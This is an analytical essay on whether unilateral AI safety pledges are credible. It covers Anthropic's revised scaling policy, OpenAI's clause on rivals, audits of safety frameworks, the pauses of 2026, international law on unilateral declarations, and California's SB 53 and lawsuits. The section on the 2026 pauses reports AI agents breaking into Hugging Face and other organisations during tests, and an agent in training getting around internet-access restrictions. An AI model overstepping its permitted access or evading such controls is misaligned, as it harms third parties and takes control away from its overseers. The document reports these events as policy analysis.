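Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its closest rival and needs six months to finish its safeguards. If it pauses for all six while the rival keeps going, the pause delays the dangerous capability by only two months, and the rival has the most advanced model for the other four. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have stayed paused for the full six months. Under version 3.0, it would pause for two months, until its lead was gone, and could then continue. The choice between the two policies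 therefore depends on whether pausing for the last four months does any good.

A unilateral pause would do harm if a more dangerous rival ignored it, as in the earlier example of two racing developers, but it might do good if it changed what others did. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted action on the underlying problem of competition. They think a Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable but defended the release anyway would cause much less alarm. Supporters of the revision reply that governments might dismiss a lone pause as alarmism, and rivals might use it to attract investors and staff. No developer has tried a long pause, so there is no direct evidence for either prediction.

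The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which Anthropic judges for itself. A company that drops a safeguard to keep up is being less careful, so there is less reason to prefer that it win. Several developers could make the same argument about one another, and each would then continue because it expected the others to.

Another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to misjudge its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff had reason to find that it had not. In the earlier condition for keeping a pledge, the chance of detection, d, depended partly on the pledger's own tests. A heavier penalty for reporting a crossed threshold can therefore make an honest report less likely. Williams and Freund accept this argument. They think Anthropic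 could have honoured the pause commitment, kept it but used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. But they also think that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some people who had relied on the pause commitment accused Anthropic of breaking its word. They said employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it, although they had always doubted that the company would pause.

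The text supports the critics to some extent. In 2023 Anthropic expected its commitments on ASL-3 models to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it described pausing in much more detail than a vague aspiration would need. It had also considered whether other developers' dangerous models should affect its own standards and decided they should not.

The usual reply, that the policy was always open to revision, is true. The first version contains a procedure for changing it, and Anthropic warned that the testing rules would probably change over time. But Anthropic also wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. Removing the duty to pause was a much larger change. Anthropic was therefore entitled under its own rules to revise the pledge, but that does not show that readers were wrong to expect the pledge to last.

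In February 2026, Anthropic publicly withdrew the commitment rather than secretly breaching it, and did so before a situation arose in which it would have had to pause for lack of safeguards. Better monitoring would have made no difference, because the policy already required the company to publish changes before they took effect. The factor that mattered was A, the audience cost of going back on the pledge. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, an explanation based on new information removed the penalty for a leader who abandoned a promise of restraint. Anthropic also offered an explanation, and whatever trust it lost did not prevent a successful stock market listing that November. Investors had many other reasons to buy, so the listing does not measure the damage to Anthropic's reputation, but the company was evidently able to bear it.

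### What the policy changed while the pledge stood

The pledge may still have affected Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that a new model needed them. These included software that screens conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considers the pressure the policy created one of its successes. The claim is plausible, since a public deadline can settle arguments between departments. But it comes from the company itself, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

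The same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. Whether or not that was right, the change made the standard easier to meet just as the company needed to meet it.

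Anthropic's public log (2026) also lists several lapses in the policy's first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some specified tests without first updating the policy. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area the company had not designed the tests to provide the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

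These failures were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them. The log is also incomplete evidence of compliance, because it contains only what Anthropic found and chose to publish.

Anthropic faced a harder judgement in February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

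Crossing this threshold would probably not have forced a pause, though the timing looks suspicious. It would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had made the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals acceptably low. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway. The next threshold was a greater threat to its plans because it required protection against theft by states. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said the highest security standard proposed for AI developers is not currently achievable.

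Anthropic has delivered some of what it promised in exchange. It published a Roadmap and a first Risk Report with version 3.0. By early April, it reported that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals by starting several ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. These are modest achievements compared with a pause, and Anthropic both set the goals and judged whether it had met them.

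### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

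OpenAI's exception was narrower in two ways than the one Anthropic had at the time. It applied only after a rival's release, which everyone can observe, whereas Anthropic could also act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival that had provoked the change, while Anthropic had set no minimum for its reduced safeguards. However, Anthropic had promised to make a case for regulation.

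One company's use of such a clause can trigger another's. Suppose that, on some scale of protection, a careless developer is at 40, OpenAI at 80 and a third company at 90. The careless developer releases a dangerous system, and OpenAI cuts its safeguards to 45, which is still higher. The third company, which has a similar clause, now has two competitors with weaker safeguards and might drop to 50. Both companies would have kept their pledges and remained more careful than the competitor they responded to, but each would have given up about 44% of the protection it promised. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but would do so only if the company counted the effect of its decision on others.

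### What audits have found

Williams and Freund count eleven more companies that followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. This was reciprocation of a sort, although governments had also asked for such documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

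*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the summit. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. In July 2025 SaferAI, the French organisation where the study originated, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

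These grades measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them. Auditors also cannot test the most important promise made at Seoul, to stop if risks became intolerable, until a company reaches that point. Anthropic had the highest score among those five companies, and seven months later it withdrew its commitment to pause.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In July 2023, seven leading developers made eight promises to the Biden administration, including to test their models before release and to protect model weights. Nine other companies joined later. The researchers used a detailed guide to score each company on public evidence that it had acted on the promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting weights,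 the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and some of those companies may have had good security that they did not describe. The method probably favors companies that publish a lot, but it is still a fair test of what a rival or a member of the public could know. Outsiders had no reason to believe that most of the companies were keeping their promise to protect their models.

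### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work without an agreement that competitors would do the same. The immediate cause was a series of accidents. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

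On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this kind of training, a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

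OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

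These decisions count against the simplest version of the claim that competition prevents a developer from stopping. OpenAI gave up a planned release and some training time while its competitors were free to continue. But the pauses that are known to have ended lasted only weeks, and each company chose which work to stop. Both also had selfish reasons to act. A model that attacks other companies' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and regulation, and customers may not want a product that ignores its instructions. The companies were responding to problems that had already occurred, so their decisions reveal little about whether a company would stop for a danger that was only predicted. Outsiders also learned of the pauses mainly from the companies or the press, and could not independently confirm that the training had stopped.

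The clearest case of reciprocation involved a promise to bring in outside evaluators. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right".

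Amodei's proposal separated what one company could do alone from what would require others, as version 3.0 had done. Admitting evaluators also demands much less of a company than pausing, and need not put it behind rivals that refuse. This may be why OpenAI could match the proposal so quickly. A matching announcement is only a first step, however, because both companies could keep their word while giving evaluators very different access.

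### What rivals did, and why it does not establish cause

Competitors kept releasing models during these months. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Anthropic itself released new versions of Claude on 1 and 22 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its pauses. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

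The dates do not show that restraint failed to spread or that rivals took advantage of it. Developers plan and train models for months before releasing them, so a launch in August or September mostly reflects earlier decisions. Any effect of OpenAI's pauses on its rivals' training would appear later, and might never become public. Google may have restricted its release in response to the new mood in the industry, or as a precaution it would have taken anyway.

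Similar restraint at two companies is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI were using similar methods, had suffered similar accidents and faced the same worried officials, so each might have paused even without the other. Meta's delay could have the same explanation. OpenAI's embedded-evaluator pledge is stronger evidence of influence, because Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. But OpenAI had just been through a damaging summer and may already have been looking for a way to reassure the public.

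## How law and public pressure hold a pledger to its word

Amodei and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators without signing a contract, but a public promise can still have legal consequences. A country can bind itself under international law by declaration alone. A company that breaks such a promise may face claims from regulators, investors or a state attorney general.

### France's promise to stop atmospheric tests

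In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to rule that French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific were illegal. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not take part. While the cases were pending, the French president's office announced on 8 June 1974 that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. Two days later the French embassy told New Zealand that the summer's tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last in the atmosphere. New Zealand saw that phrase as an escape clause. In July the president repeated the promise without the phrase, and in October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

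In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself through public statements to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, although New Zealand's prime minister had maintained in November, seven weeks earlier, that France had given no assurance. The Court reasoned that a state's public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound by it, even if no other state offers anything in return, accepts the declaration or replies. Judges determine that intention by interpreting the statement, and should read it narrowly when it limits the state's freedom. The form matters little, so a statement at a press conference can be enough. The Court then decided, by nine votes to six, that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object because France had already promised what New Zealand wanted.

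France had always insisted that its tests were lawful, so its statements could easily have been announcements of policy rather than promises. The journal article *Word Made Law* points out that the Court avoided deciding whether the tests were illegal. Finding a binding promise let the judges do that, which is a reason to doubt that another court would find one so readily. The promise also required little of France, since its programme could by then continue underground. In 1995 France announced new underground tests after a three-year moratorium, and New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The Court refused because the 1974 obligation concerned only atmospheric tests.

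### How the test became narrower

In 1986 five of the Court's judges settled a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist in 1975 that his country would accept the findings of an African mediation commission even if it drew the border through his own capital. The judges found no intention to be bound. They reasoned that France could hardly have negotiated with the whole world, whereas Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement with obligations on both sides but had not.

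The Frontier Dispute judgment makes it harder to treat an unmatched pledge as binding when it is aimed at one rival. In 2025, for example, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits if the United States did the same. The two governments could have put those terms in a treaty, so a court would probably treat the offer as an invitation to agree rather than an obligation.

Twenty years after that judgment, the International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted ten guiding principles on such declarations. A declaration binds only if its terms are "clear and specific" and its maker has the authority to commit the state, as presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do. It creates no obligation for other states, including rivals, unless they clearly accept one. The declaring state cannot revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on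 what the declaration says about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

The Commission also considers how other states reacted. A declaration does not need a reply to be binding, but replies can show how other states understood it. When the five permanent members of the Security Council gave non-nuclear states assurances in 1995 about not using nuclear weapons against them, those states doubted that the assurances were binding. The Commission thought the wording justified the doubt. By contrast, it considered the public nature of Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal an important sign that Egypt meant to commit itself.

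On these principles, Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge of 1982 was probably binding. In a message that his foreign minister read to the UN General Assembly, he said that the Soviet Union "assumes an obligation" not to use nuclear weapons first, with immediate effect. He was head of state, he addressed the whole world, and he attached no conditions. The Warsaw Pact's plans for early nuclear strikes do not change this, because the test is the intention a state expresses, not what it privately plans. Russia abandoned the pledge in 1993. It could have argued that the collapse of the Soviet Union was a fundamental change, but no court has considered the question.

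The American-drafted declaration on military AI is also non-binding by design, since it describes only what states "should" do. A government that endorsed the declaration and then ignored it would embarrass itself but would not break any obligation created by the text.

Even a binding pledge may never reach a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia and China have not accepted it for disputes in general. Between these rivals, a pledge's legal status mainly affects how much political damage a breach causes, because critics can call the breach unlawful as well as dishonest.

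### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

A company does not normally take on a legal duty just by announcing that it intends to be bound. American law usually covers its public promises indirectly, through rules against misleading people.

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A voluntary promise can become enforceable in the following steps:

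1. A company makes a specific claim to customers, for example that it tests every model in an isolated environment.
2. Evidence emerges that it did not do so.
3. The FTC investigates, then sues or negotiates an order that forbids further misstatements, often for 20 years.
4. If the company violates the order, the FTC can seek a penalty for each violation.

A company usually pays more for violating a settlement order than for the conduct that led to it. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 without paying a fine, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

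Deception law applies more easily to claims about present conduct than to promises about the future. A company that sincerely promises to pause, then publicly changes its mind, has not necessarily deceived anybody. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment would therefore be hard to challenge as deception, but secretly training a model during an announced pause would be a much clearer case.

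Investors can sue under securities law. In an ordinary fraud case, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, and that they relied on it and lost money because of it. Courts often dismiss claims based on general statements such as "safety is our priority", reasoning that no reasonable investor would rely on them. More specific statements are riskier for the company. After an explosion killed 29 men at one of Massey Energy's coal mines in 2010, shareholders sued over what the company had said about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

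Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 increased its exposure to lawsuits from investors. A company that goes public is liable to investors for material misstatements in its offering documents even if it made them honestly, and the legal protection for corporate forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. However, shareholders can recover only if they lose money, so they would have little basis to sue if breaking a safety promise made the company more profitable.

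### California's duty to keep a published promise

California has gone further by making large developers publish safety promises and keep them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and risks from models the company uses internally.

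The law also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can establish a violation by comparing what a developer's framework promised with what the developer did, without finding a customer whom the developer misled. The law therefore also covers a sincere company that falls short, and it makes secretly breaking a promise riskier. But the company largely decides how strict its promises are, and it can openly weaken them if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

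### The complaints and suits of 2026

The Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, has made the best-known allegations under SB 53. In February it said that OpenAI had released a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only when a model both posed a high risk of cyberattack and could work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

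The group's complaint in September depended less on interpretation. In May OpenAI had promised in a published framework to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of human control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released three models without publishing any of these ratings. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and it had assessed the models under another of its own frameworks. These are still a campaign group's allegations, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

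SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied instead on older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

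California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

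Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and no court has yet ruled on his claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would pay $400,000 in total. Penalties on that scale would matter far less than the orders, but the total would be much larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation.

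Other officials have also taken action against OpenAI. Florida sued in June under its deceptive trade practices law, among other laws (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). By November, at least eight states had cases pending over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. These cases concern an everyday product, so they are only loosely related to pledges of restraint. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of 15 states also demanded that OpenAI explain what happened, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

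### The incentive to promise less

A company may prefer a vague pledge if breaking a precise one is expensive. Suppose a precise pledge earns a company trust worth 10 units and a vague one earns trust worth 7. Breaking the precise pledge would cost 20 units in penalties and legal fees, while nobody could prove a breach of the vague one. A careless company with a 20% chance of breaking the precise pledge would expect a net gain of 6 units from it (10 minus 20% of 20), so it would choose the vague one. A careful company with a 5% chance would expect a net gain of 9 and choose the precise one.

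Enforcement can make precise promises more believable, because careless companies stop making them. It works less well if careful companies cannot predict whether they will keep their promises. In a field as new as AI, even a well-run company might think it has a 20% chance of breaking a precise promise, and then careful and careless companies would both make vague promises instead.

Anthropic's Roadmap sets goals, and the company promises only to consider a pause, which is the kind of wording this incentive would produce. Anthropic published the Roadmap less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it had already loosened its commitments in 2024, so the timing is poor evidence that the law was responsible.

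A company can also separate the promises that regulators enforce from the rest. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document behind the September complaint, as a separate text focused on what it calls "specific regulatory obligations". A developer could keep such a document thin and put its more impressive commitments elsewhere. OpenAI did not simply do this, since the Midas Project says the company's main safety framework has no assessment for loss of control, whereas the regulatory one does. The regulatory framework's four risk categories match those in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which suggests that regulators can limit evasion by specifying what a company must address.

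Governments have a similar incentive to word their pledges carefully, because courts read a state's promises narrowly and careful wording preserves its freedom to act. A government can also avoid a legal obligation altogether by calling its pledge political. A rival can learn something from that choice, but less than it might seem, because a sincere government may also want to avoid being taken to court.

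### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary pledges can prepare the way for law. A dozen companies had published safety frameworks by the time California passed it, so legislators could make an existing practice mandatory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. But the voluntary model may also have limited what legislators asked for. California's governor vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53.

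The chemical industry's experience gives reason to doubt that a shared promise improves conduct by itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental commitments that members had to accept. The program had no outside inspection at first and no meaningful penalty for members that ignored it.

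*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, used official figures on toxic emissions to compare the programme's members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies were using the programme's good name to hide poor performance. Companies chose whether to join, however, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways that slowed their improvement.

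The study measured pollution and did not test whether Responsible Care weakened regulation. Its emissions figures came from disclosures required by a law Congress passed in 1986, before the programme began. Those disclosures let outsiders judge whether the voluntary promise had reduced pollution, and SB 53's reporting rules could similarly let them judge AI developers' pledges.

People disagree about how the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 will work. The companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and a supervising board committee. These promises were not strictly unilateral, because several American competitors made them together, but a developer that did not sign is free to ignore them.

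The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, supports this approach because companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes. It also argues that publishing the commitments could allow the FTC to punish companies that break them. It worries mainly about the government, because the accord does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust" or what penalties officials may impose. In that respect, a vague voluntary accord could leave companies with less protection from arbitrary treatment than a statute would.

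Critics think the accord's purpose is to avoid a statute. According to Nautilus, the psychologist Gary Marcus summarised its message as "We agree not to be regulated", whereas Trump called it "morally binding". The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that companies could define safety for themselves and that the text set no consequences for a breach. Vague terms would also make an FTC case difficult, because the agency would have to show what a reasonable customer thought the company had promised.

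The signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which legislators could later quote against them. The accord has not stopped states from acting, as California sued OpenAI seven weeks after it. Its effect on Congress is harder to judge because nobody can observe which bills Congress would have passed without it.

### Who can impose a political price

Legislatures have the most power because they can replace a disappointing promise with a legal duty, but they tend to act late. For example, the gap in SB 53 became a political issue only after AI agents had attacked a real company.

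Allies can embarrass a government even when its rivals have no influence over it. Australia and New Zealand took France to court, although neither was in an arms race with it. In 1973 New Zealand also sent a frigate with a cabinet minister aboard to protest near the French test site. The two countries were willing to strain their friendship with France because fallout could reach their territory. An ally would have less reason to object if a breach would not harm it, or if it expected to gain from the breach.

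Employees often know about a breach before anyone else, but they may lose their jobs if they reveal it. SB 53 protects some who report serious dangers, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Employees can also resign publicly, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. His resignation and the concerns he posted online set off the wave of warnings that preceded Amodei's essay, Nautilus reports. His resignation may therefore have helped produce a new pledge, which a company can offer more easily than a penalty for breaking an old one.

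Campaigners can keep public attention on an issue and bring it to officials. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 groups urged Bonta to revisit the agreement under which OpenAI had completed its conversion to a for-profit structure (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition argued that evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman showed that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable mission. Campaigners can also notice what is missing from a company's publications, as the Midas Project did, but they cannot force the company to release internal documents. Bonta can issue subpoenas, but he says OpenAI has responded mostly with material it had already made public.
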